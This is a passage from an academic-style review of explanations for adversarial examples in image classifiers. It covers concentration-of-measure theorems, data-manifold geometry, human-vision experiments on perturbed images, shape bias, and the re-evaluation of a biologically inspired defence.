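If the images fill the cube uniformly, $U$ is 1, and a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.3% of them in any dimension. In a large colour photograph, a perturbation of this length changes each pixel value by less than one brightness step on average.

But images drawn uniformly from the cube look like static. If the images of a class instead occupy only half the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, $U$ is at least $2^{3072}$, and the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations shorter than about 26, roughly half the diagonal of the cube. The theorem is also weak for $L_\infty$ attacks, because the bound for them is the same expression and guarantees nothing at a budget of 8/255, even when $U$ is 1.

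To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of $b$ by $b$ identical pixels. A classifier for the large images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. Averaging shortens any perturbation by a factor of at least $b$, so the best possible robustness per pixel is the same at both sizes. Ordinary networks still became more vulnerable as the digits grew. Training must be the cause, since the best possible robustness had not changed. Adversarially trained networks followed the predicted scaling.

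Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to have almost the same number of dimensions. Both datasets have the same number of classes. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attribute much of this difference to the greater variety of the photographs, which spreads them more widely through the input space.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the assumption about density with one about how images arise. A generator $g$ turns a vector of $k$ random normal numbers into an image, and a change of length $t$ in the vector changes the image by at most $Lt$. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images with an adversarial example within $\eta$ is at least

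$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)} .$$

At $\eta=2L$ this is 83%. After suitable scaling, the length of a typical image grows as $\sqrt k$, so $2L$ is a tiny fraction of that length when $k$ is large and the generator is smooth. The fraction depends on $k$, the number of ways in which images vary, and the number of pixels does not appear in it.

For a generator with $k=100$ trained on CIFAR-10, the theorem predicts that a quarter of the images have adversarial examples within 10% of the image's length, whatever the classifier. For an ordinary wide residual network, a quarter of the images had one within 0.02%, a distance 500 times smaller, so the theorem may be correct and still explain very little of this network's vulnerability. Schmidt and colleagues object that such a bound applies to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues instead conclude that if people are robust, no smooth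 generator with a very large $k$ can describe natural images.

Concentration can come from a network's weights instead of its inputs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies an isoperimetric inequality to the set of all rotations to prove that various convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Like the other theorems on random weights, this one does not cover trained networks.

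### Data that occupy very little space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call such data "concentrated", but "localised" is less confusing, because concentration of measure describes data that are spread out.

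Localisation is necessary because a robustly classified image must be at least $\epsilon$ inside the region for its class, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume lies in a thin layer at its surface. For example, if the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, all the robustly classified images of that class must fit in less than a trillionth of the ball's volume.

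Localisation is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same small set, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Each class $k$ has a set $S_k$ that contains all but a share $\delta$ of the class's images, and at most a share $\gamma$ of the class's images lie within $2\epsilon$ of another class's set. A classifier can then give the label $k$ to everything within $\epsilon$ of $S_k$, except where these regions overlap, and its robust error is at most $\delta+\gamma$. This result is consistent with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, which guarantees nothing for localised data because their $U$ is huge. The proof does not give a general way to learn the sets from examples.

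### An experiment on image resolution

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested whether real images are localised and whether larger images are easier to attack. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to several sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the subject. They used three datasets: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten image generators, where the network has to identify which generator made each picture.

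To estimate the volume of a class, they fitted a box around its images along the directions in which the images vary most and least. The volume shrank at least exponentially with the number of inputs. If $n$ is the number of inputs and the volume is $e^{-\lambda n}$, the average $\lambda$ for the seeds rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. Even with $\lambda$ at 0.80, the cube theorem guarantees adversarial examples only for perturbations that change a typical pixel value by about half its range. The estimates are rough because the method needs more images than dimensions, and they had to create most of the images by altering the originals. But the measured perturbations are so much smaller that the guarantee would not cover them even with a moderate error in $\lambda$.

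For the attacks, they used images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. They combined four network designs with ordinary training, adversarial training and two ways of cleaning the input, which gave 192 trained networks. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, with the mean squared change converted to an $L_2$ length in the last two columns.

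| Dataset | Images and classes | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | $L_2$ length, 64 pixels | $L_2$ length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 4,500 in 15 | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 15,000 in 30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 17,411 in 10 | 0.0000711 | 0.0000031 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of about 6 to 23, so the attacks became much harder to see. The total length of the perturbation still rose in every case, but by less than it would have with a fixed change per pixel. The largest images have 39 times as many inputs as the smallest, so a fixed change per pixel would have made the perturbation 6.25 times as long. The cube theorem would suggest no increase in length for spread-out data, and the growth of gradients with dimension predicts much the same.

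The results for CLIP, one of the network designs, make it doubtful that the number of inputs alone is responsible. CLIP always received pictures resized to 224 by 224 pixels, yet on the food pictures, the mean squared change needed to fool it after ordinary training fell by a factor of 6.5 as the originals grew. Larger originals also contain finer detail, which a network may come to depend on. The drop was greatest for the image generators, where the network probably has to rely on faint traces. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks.

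They also measured how much larger a perturbation must be to force a particular wrong label. Averaged over the target labels, the mean squared change was 2.2 to 3.9 times that of an attack that accepts any wrong label, so the perturbation was only 1.5 to 2 times as long. This helps explain why an attacker can choose the wrong label so freely.

A little evidence comes from outside vision. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) varied the number of features that a network-intrusion detector used. As the number rose from 12 to 30, attacks became less successful against several detectors, but as it rose further to 123, attack success increased steeply. Adding features, like increasing image resolution, changes the information available to the model as well as the input dimension.

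### Where training data set no limits

When data are concentrated in a small part of the input space, most of the space is empty, and training examples do not directly restrict a classifier's outputs there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute the vulnerability to adversarial examples to the codimension, which is the difference between the dimension of the input space and that of the data manifold.

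For a network trained by gradient descent on data in a flat subspace, it is possible to see exactly what happens in the extra directions. The gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer unit's weights is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number:

$$\nabla_{w}L=\sum_i c_i\,x_i .$$

Every update therefore lies in the subspace, so the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value throughout training. If images with 3,072 values lay in a subspace of 100 dimensions, the network's response to changes in the other 2,972 dimensions would still depend on those random starting weights.

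Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that these leftover weights can make a trained network vulnerable. The network's gradient perpendicular to the data is large, so a small $L_2$ perturbation in that direction changes the label. Starting from smaller weights or penalising large ones makes the network more robust, which is consistent with the leftover weights being the cause. The result also shows how the theorems on random networks can remain relevant after training. But photographs do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. They usually vary a little in nearly every direction, so training changes all the weights to some extent. The proof does not establish how much of their initial randomness survives in a deep network.

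### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Leaving the manifold can't be the whole cause of adversarial examples, because attacks that stay on it can also succeed. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the inner sphere, where the manifold is known exactly. For photographs, Fawzi and colleagues used their generator as an approximate manifold and changed its input vector instead of the pixels. The table gives the perturbation length needed to reach an adversarial example for a quarter of the generated images, as a percentage of the typical image's length.

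| Data and network | Any perturbation | Perturbation along the generator's manifold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 0.39% | 3.3% | 8.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 1.4% | 3.1% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.02% | 0.59% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, the same design with adversarial training | 0.20% | 0.83% | 4.2 |

Under the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule for flat boundaries, confining an attack to a random flat subspace of 100 dimensions would multiply the distance by about 5.5. Only the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 exceeded this by a wide margin, so the evidence for special vulnerability in directions off the manifold is strong only for that network. Adversarial training made that kind of network ten times as robust to unrestricted attacks but only 1.4 times as robust along the manifold. This fits the idea that adversarial training mainly improves robustness off the manifold,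 although the generator is an imperfect model of photographs.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that a classifier can, in principle, avoid off-manifold weakness by replacing each input with the nearest image that the generator can produce and classifying that instead. If the perturbed input is at a distance $r$ from the original, the replacement is at most $r$ from the perturbed input and so at most $2r$ from the original. The unrestricted margin is therefore at least half the margin along the manifold. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this would raise the unrestricted margin from 0.02% to about 0.3%. The classifier would still be vulnerable to perturbations along the manifold, because the replacement leaves those inputs unchanged.

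Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, propose separate explanations for adversarial examples on and off the data manifold. They found that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but that adversarial examples also exist on it. They regard those on the manifold as ordinary generalisation errors, and report that training on them improves accuracy on clean images. On this view, better generalisation removes these errors, but a network that generalises well can still be vulnerable off the manifold.

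### Why detection is hard

The off-manifold explanation also suggests that a detector could recognise adversarial examples by their distance from natural images. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 paper. For the two spheres, Gilmer and colleagues argue that no such detector can work, because almost every error is a short distance from some correctly classified point. Nothing distinguishes an error that an attacker finds there from an ordinary one.

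For photographs, failed detectors are only weak evidence that adversarial examples lie on the manifold. An attacker can fool the detector along with the classifier, and the available models of the manifold are too coarse to measure distances as small as an adversarial perturbation. For example, the autoencoder of Shamir and colleagues altered clean CIFAR-10 images about 26 times as much as an adversarial perturbation does, so a detector that relied on its reconstruction error would probably miss the attack.

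*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a Bayesian neural network that would not need a separate detector, because it estimates its own uncertainty. The network also treats all rotations of an input alike. On the two spheres, an ideal version would classify every point on the manifold correctly and become uncertain away from it. Building such a model requires knowing in advance which changes to an input leave its class unchanged, which is simple for spheres but not for photographs.

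## Explanations from comparison with human vision

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that adversarial examples exist because people and networks classify images by different rules. Nobody can write down the human rule, so training conveys it to a network only indirectly, through labelled images made of fixed grids of pixels. The network's rule agrees with the human one on most images, including noisy ones, but an attacker can search for the exceptions.

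In this form, the explanation adds little to the definition of an adversarial example. A perturbation counts as harmless because people see no relevant difference, so whatever causes adversarial examples, a network that agreed with people on every image close to a photograph would have none there. For the comparison to explain anything, researchers have to identify a property that human vision has and networks lack, and show that a network with that property has larger margins. The explanation also assumes that small perturbations do not fool people, which few researchers had tested before 2018.

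### Brief glimpses of perturbed images

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) could not compute an input gradient for people, so they relied on transfer from neural networks. They calculated each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer in front of the networks to blur the image towards its edges, as the retina does, so that the attack could not depend on detail that the eye misses.

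Thirty-eight people then had to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast noise patterns that interrupted the brain's processing of it. The perturbation changed pixels by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People could see the perturbation, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the original animal or vegetable.

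As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. On two networks that were not used in the attack, the upright perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers. People were also less accurate with the upright version than with the flipped one. This was true of 22 of the 35 participants who saw cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who saw spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who saw vegetables. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment with the same design and the same number of participants in each group, so the data are probably the same. They found that the error rate increased by 4 to 9 percentage points.

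The perturbation could have caused some of these mistakes just by making the picture harder to recognise. Elsayed and colleagues added trials without a right answer to test this. Participants might see an aeroplane with a slightly stronger perturbation towards "dog" and be asked whether it was a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of classes, they chose the attack's target class more often than chance. A picture that was only harder to recognise would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the perturbation must have contained something that people associate with the target class.

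The conditions were chosen to make people err. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that baseline accuracy was only about 75%, that the two classes were always similar, and that the pictures were large enough to extend into the blurry edge of the visual field. Part of the effect may also come from perturbations hiding informative details that the flipped version would leave visible. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one.

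### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can work out the label a network gives a strange image. In most of their eight experiments, online participants saw such an image and picked the label they thought the network had given it. Many of the images were "fooling images", patterns that look like no particular object but that a network labels with confidence. These are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because there is no original image that the network classified correctly. The other images were altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with altered surfaces.

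Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the network.

| Images | Number of options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
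| Fooling images | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different results when there are many options. With 48 labels, a participant who matched the network on two images out of 48 counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of participants guessing at random would have counted as agreeing. Among the 335 people who chose from 48 labels, nobody matched the network on as many as half of the images.

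Much of the remaining agreement seems to come from participants making educated guesses. One fooling image contains a glowing orange curve, and a network labels it "volcano". If the other options are random objects, "volcano" is a sensible choice, but a lighter, a missile and a table lamp can also have a glowing orange curve. Dujmović and colleagues chose competing labels like these for ten images. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% among participants given randomly chosen labels. The network had all of the competing labels available too, but gave its own label a probability above 99%.

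They then replaced the ten images with others produced by the same method for the same classes. When they used the least recognisable image for each class, people agreed with the networks less often than expected by chance. If people and networks had represented these classes in the same way, the choice of image should have mattered much less.

Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that people could decipher the best-known kind of adversarial example, such as a picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after tiny changes to every pixel. They suggest the reason may lie in the eye rather than in how people recognise objects. Some of these changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor, so a viewer sees the original picture. Zhou and Firestone conjecture that if the noise is visible and the attack transfers well, people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class. But Dujmović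 and colleagues found that agreement between people and networks was low and variable, even for images that fooled several networks.

### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. They showed two versions of one photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so even a weak influence of the perturbation could show up in people's choices. The largest change to a pixel was 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three main experiments.

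The most convincing of the three compared perturbations towards two different classes. For example, participants might see two pictures of the same omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks they had to pick the more cat-like picture and in others the more truck-like one. Their choices depended on the question, which a general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture would not explain. Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, participants chose the picture predicted by the networks 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and this bias grew with the size of the perturbation.

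At the smallest perturbation size, two brightness steps, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network not used to create the perturbations made it 85.3% of the time. Veerabadran and colleagues note that inattentive participants pull the human figure towards 50%, but they do not think this explains most of the difference. Participants also made few mistakes when classifying single pictures, even with changes of 16 steps. So people respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks, but the effect on people is far too weak to change which object they see.

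How much an adversarial perturbation affects people depends heavily on the network it was calculated to fool. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found that perturbations calculated against adversarially trained networks often changed the category that people reported, and could steer them towards a chosen one. Perturbations of the same size from ordinary networks had little effect. These perturbations were small compared with the differences between photographs, but much larger than those needed to fool an ordinary network. Perturbations that fool an adversarially trained network often contain visible parts of objects from the target class, so people who change their answer may be describing the altered picture correctly.

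### What would count as fooling a person

Wichmann and Geirhos hold that there are no known adversarial examples for human vision. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change of at most 1% of the brightness range per pixel can make people mistake a picture of bananas for a crocodile. An ordinary ResNet-50 makes this mistake when the picture is changed within that limit. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show the altered picture at the centre of a person's gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and have the person choose "crocodile" over "banana".

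None of the experiments comes close to this. The smallest perturbations in the side-by-side comparisons fall within the budget, since 1% of the range is about 2.5 brightness steps, but they only shifted a preference between two pictures. Elsayed and colleagues caused real errors, but their budget was more than twelve times as large and people had to choose between similar classes. Wichmann and Geirhos also exclude visual illusions and ambiguous pictures, such as the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. These work only for particular images, while an attacker can alter almost any photograph to fool a network.

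Elsayed and colleagues use a wider definition and argue that adversarial examples need not be imperceptible. Requiring imperceptibility would rule out adversarial examples for people, because a change that alters what someone sees is by definition perceptible. They reject a definition based on disagreement with people because it would also rule out such examples. In their experiment, the correct label is the one people gave the clean photograph, and a mistake is any other answer after a change small enough to preserve the class.

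The two sides therefore disagree less about the results than about what to call them. The formal definition sets a correct label and a fixed budget for altering the image. Under that definition, a person who is almost undecided about a blurred picture could also have an adversarial example, since a tiny alteration might change the person's answer. Such cases would not be surprising, but networks have adversarial examples close to nearly every image, even ones they classify with great confidence, and nobody has found anything comparable in people.

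### Attacks without a human gradient

The failure to find such examples does not prove that human vision is robust, just as a failed attack on a network does not prove that the network is robust. The attacks on people have also been weak. They all rely on transfer from networks that differ from the brain in many ways, and people's answers vary from one trial to the next and depend on what they saw before. Elsayed and colleagues say that people with unlimited time might still be highly vulnerable to perturbations that these networks cannot reveal.

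Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that human vision proves that a system can be both accurate and robust. He points out that visual illusions take skill and effort to create, whereas a single step along the gradient is often enough to fool a network. But that step requires access to the network's gradient, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from vision and how much from the attacker's access.

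There is also a theoretical reason not to assume that none of people's errors lie close to pictures they recognise. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* gives an inequality for any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image. If such a classifier gets even a small share of a photograph's noisy copies wrong, many of those copies have errors close to them. People also make mistakes under noise, so something similar may be true of them, although their answers to the same image can vary and the result concerns noisy pictures rather than clean ones.

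Brain recordings offer a more direct test. In a brain-imaging study that Veerabadran and colleagues describe, early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. Information about the perturbations therefore reaches the brain, at least when they are large enough to see. In another study, researchers trained a network to match the responses of face-selective neurons in monkeys, then used it to alter images towards a target category. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, although the changes were not subtle.

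*Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find small image perturbations that disrupt the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. These perturbations changed the responses of single neurons about as much as they changed those of units in adversarially trained networks. If the same is true of people, their robustness cannot come from single neurons being insensitive to small changes. It could come from the way the brain combines many neurons, or people could be less robust than researchers usually assume. The comparison was with adversarially trained networks, so the brain could still be much more robust than ordinary networks.

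### Shape and texture

The most popular proposal is that networks lack people's reliance on shape. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Wichmann and Geirhos report that people classified these pictures almost entirely by shape, even though they saw each one for only 200 milliseconds. Networks trained on ImageNet classified them by texture in 57% to 83% of cases, depending on the network's design. BagNet, a network that can use only small patches of a photograph and cannot represent overall shape, still performs about as well as several standard networks.

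Tiny changes to the pixels can't alter an object's outline much, so a classifier that relied on outlines should be hard to fool. Borji adds that the edges found by a standard edge detector stay almost the same under small adversarial perturbations. He suggests that convolution favours texture because far more pixels belong to the surfaces of objects than to their boundaries.

However, the texture in these experiments is plainly visible. A perturbation of 8/255 does not turn fur into elephant skin, so a network could rely on texture and still ignore faint patterns. Texture bias explains adversarial examples only if the network detects texture through details that a small perturbation can imitate, and the experiments with conflicting pictures do not test this. Both the texture explanation and the account of non-robust features require predictive patterns that are faint as well as unfamiliar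 to people.

Networks with a stronger shape bias are not always more robust. In a 2021 comparison of 52 networks, Geirhos and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks and CLIP both relied more on shape than earlier networks did, though still less than people. Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but CLIP remains easy to attack. Rather than shape bias making networks robust, adversarial training may push them towards shape because fainter cues no longer help them.

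The side-by-side experiments give some support to the idea that people and networks both use shape. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one based on self-attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. The self-attention network relied on shape slightly more often, in 46.9% of decisions compared with 41.7%. When people saw two perturbations aimed at the same class, one from each network, they clearly preferred the self-attention network's as the better example of that class. Its perturbations contained more edges, and participants tended to choose the picture with the stronger edges. These results are evidence about which patterns people share with networks, but they don't show what would make a network robust, because both networks were vulnerable.

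### Eyes, early vision and feedback

A network receives the whole image at the same resolution, while a person sees sharply only near the centre of their gaze. A faint, fine pattern at the edge of the visual field has no effect on a person, even if a network would respond to it strongly. Elsayed and colleagues used a layer that imitates this blur, and suspected that it mattered to their attack. In an informal check on one picture of a cat, the perturbation looked less like a dog when they left the layer out.

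The eye also moves constantly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan note that even its smallest involuntary movements shift the image by at least the width of the finest detail it can resolve. They suggest that people recognise objects from a stream of slightly different views, and that an attack would have to work on most of these views at once. The small movements are usually thought to stop the image from fading on the retina, so robustness would be an additional benefit.

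In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) copied a later stage of human vision. They replaced the first layers of a network with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. The model's filters respond to edges of particular sizes and orientations, as cells in that area do, and the model adds random noise like that of real neurons. It made several networks more robust to attacks without adversarial training, partly because of the noise. The noise also makes the result harder to interpret, because it can weaken an attack that does not average its gradient over many runs.

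In the brain, later stages of vision also send signals back to earlier ones. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that this feedback helps to protect people, because people who saw images too briefly for much feedback made mistakes that they avoided with more time. But more time also improves human vision in other ways, and the experiment cannot separate those effects from the effect of feedback. Wichmann and Geirhos add that any network with feedback that runs for a limited time is equivalent to a deeper network without it. Feedback might make a robust solution need less computation or be easier to learn, but a network without feedback could in principle compute the same answers.

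Veerabadran and colleagues list other differences that might matter. People learn from richer experience than a collection of photographs, use their vision for many tasks besides naming objects, and represent a scene as separate objects in three dimensions. Other researchers have reported that larger training sets, training on several tasks, or an explicit representation of depth and objects made networks more robust. If each of these changes helps a little, a single missing mechanism is less likely to explain why networks are vulnerable.

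### A defence modelled on eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based a defence on their ideas about the eye. Their network, a 152-layer ResNet, classifies each CIFAR image from four versions stacked together, with resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on each side. Each version has random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour.

The defence also takes a prediction from each of several layers of the network, because an attack that makes the last layer classify a dog as a car often leaves earlier layers classifying it as a dog. A simple average of these predictions would let one extreme score dominate, so the defence combines them with a method called CrossMax. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. Then, for each class, it subtracts the highest score that any layer gives that class. Finally, it takes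 a middling score for each class, such as the third highest across the layers, and picks the class with the largest one.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used no adversarial training and reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. These results were comparable to those of the best adversarially trained networks, and would have been strong evidence that looking at images in a human way gives networks what they lack. Attacks that started from scratch and targeted a particular class also produced recognisable pictures of that class.

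Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it in several ways. The loss varied so sharply from point to point that the gradient was a poor guide for the attacks. Averaging over the random changes made the loss smoother. CrossMax also hindered the attacks, so they calculated perturbations against a copy of the network that replaced CrossMax with a simple average, then applied them to the real network.

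| Attack, each step added to the one before | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, on its own | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from the difficulty of attacking the network, and even the last row is only an upper bound. The figures come from 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. Zhang and colleagues corrected an earlier version of their report, in which a bug had made the perturbations ten times too large. They could not test the larger and adversarially trained versions of the defence because these were not public.

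In an earlier experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also applied CrossMax to ten ordinary ResNet18 networks, which did not use multiple resolutions or any other feature modelled on the eye. With a perturbation budget of 6/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 times as high as with ordinary averaging. This would be surprising if human-like vision were the source of the robustness, but not if CrossMax mainly hid the gradient from the attack.

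The re-evaluated defence is also a counterexample to a more general idea, proposed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, that a model will be robust if the perturbations that change its answers look meaningful to people. It has meaningful gradients but very little robustness, as did ME-Net, an older defence. Zhang and colleagues also list biologically inspired processing among earlier ideas that failed as defences. These failures mean that the best results offered in support of the explanation were largely measurement errors. Eye movements and early vision may still contribute to human robustness, since the models copied them only roughly.

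### Images that networks recognise and people do not

The mismatch with human vision also occurs in the opposite direction, when an image has changed so much that people no longer recognise it but the network still gives the original label. Borji studied such images in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (July 2026). The attack lowers the loss for the correct label while keeping the image at least a set distance from the original. Nie and colleagues had made similar images for large ImageNet networks in 2025, but neither they nor Borji, in earlier work, had tested whether people fail to recognise them.

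Borji used a ResNet18 to alter CIFAR-10 images and showed them to five people, who could also answer "cannot tell". He compared their answers with those of VGG-11, a second network that was not used in the attack. As a control, he used random noise of the same $L_2$ length. ResNet18 classified every altered image correctly, with almost 100% confidence.

| $L_2$ length of the change | People, altered images | People, random noise | Second network, altered images | Second network, random noise |
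|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 81% | 96.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 44% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 5% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The human results are very rough, because there were only five participants and each figure for altered images is based on 12 to 40 answers. But people recognised almost none of the altered images at the largest size, while the second network still got nearly half of them right. Guessing would get only 10% right, so the altered images must contain patterns that both networks use and people do not. With random noise, but only at the smaller sizes, people did far better than the network.

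Borji also tested whether reliance on shape explains the gap. The attack destroyed the texture of the images much sooner than their edges, so a network that relied more on shape should have recognised the attacked images better. Vision transformers usually rely more on shape than convolutional networks do, but a small one did worse on these images than VGG-11, which is convolutional. He concludes that texture bias does not explain the gap, although a single small transformer is limited evidence.

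An adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 45% also gave the same answers after these large changes. Borji takes this to mean that robustness to small perturbations does not help with the reverse problem. If he is right, human and machine vision differ in much more than whatever makes networks vulnerable to small perturbations, and training can remove part of that vulnerability without removing the broader difference. But the five participants saw only images made with the ordinary ResNet18. Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks turned noise into recognisable horses and dogs, so people might well have recognised the images for which the adversarially trained network kept its original answers.

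## Whether a robust classifier exists and whether training can find it

Adversarial examples come from the data if even the best possible classifier for a task would have them. If that classifier would be robust, something prevents training from finding it. The main difference between data and model explanations is which of these cases applies to photographs.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four mutually exclusive reasons why all known classifiers might be vulnerable. There may be no robust classifier, finding one may take too much data or too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. The list leaves out the size of the network, which later work treats as a possible cause. Adding it gives four questions:

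| Question | Where the cause lies if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does an accurate and robust classifier exist? | In the data |
| Are there enough examples to identify it? | In the data, though more examples would help |
| Is the network large enough to express it? | In the model, though the size needed depends on the data |
| Can an efficient algorithm find it? | In a limit on all practical learning methods, which fits neither family |

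If all four answers are yes, the fault lies with current networks and training methods, as model explanations claim.

### Images with a known best classifier

Nobody knows the Bayes-optimal classifier for real photographs, because computing it requires the probability of every possible image in each class. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, made their own images instead. For one dataset, they fitted one statistical model to photographs of smiling faces and another to unsmiling faces, then drew new images from both. The Bayes-optimal classifier for these images picks the class whose model gives the image the higher probability. They made 12 datasets of faces and three of digits. The images are blurry but realistic, and the Bayes-optimal classifier gets nearly all of them right.

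Each model approximates the curved manifold of a class with many flat pieces and adds a little noise around them. Richardson and Weiss proved that the best classifier is robust if the noise is very small and equal everywhere and the pieces all have the same spread. Under these conditions, this classifier assigns an image to the class with the nearest piece, so changing the label takes a perturbation at least half as long as the distance between the classes, regardless of the number of pixels.

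The best classifier is vulnerable if one class varies much less than the other in some direction. Suppose a single coordinate has mean 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class A and 1 in class B. The two normal densities are equal about 0.03 from zero, so the best classifier assigns inputs within that distance to A and the rest to B. It classifies 98.7% of inputs correctly, yet every correctly classified member of A is within about 0.03 of the boundary. Richardson and Weiss created a similar asymmetry in their images by adding a much noisier component to each class. Changing the classification from "male" to "female" then took a perturbation of average length 0.9, compared with 3.3 for the symmetric version. On these faces, perturbations shorter than 1.5 are almost invisible, while those of about 3 visibly change the face.

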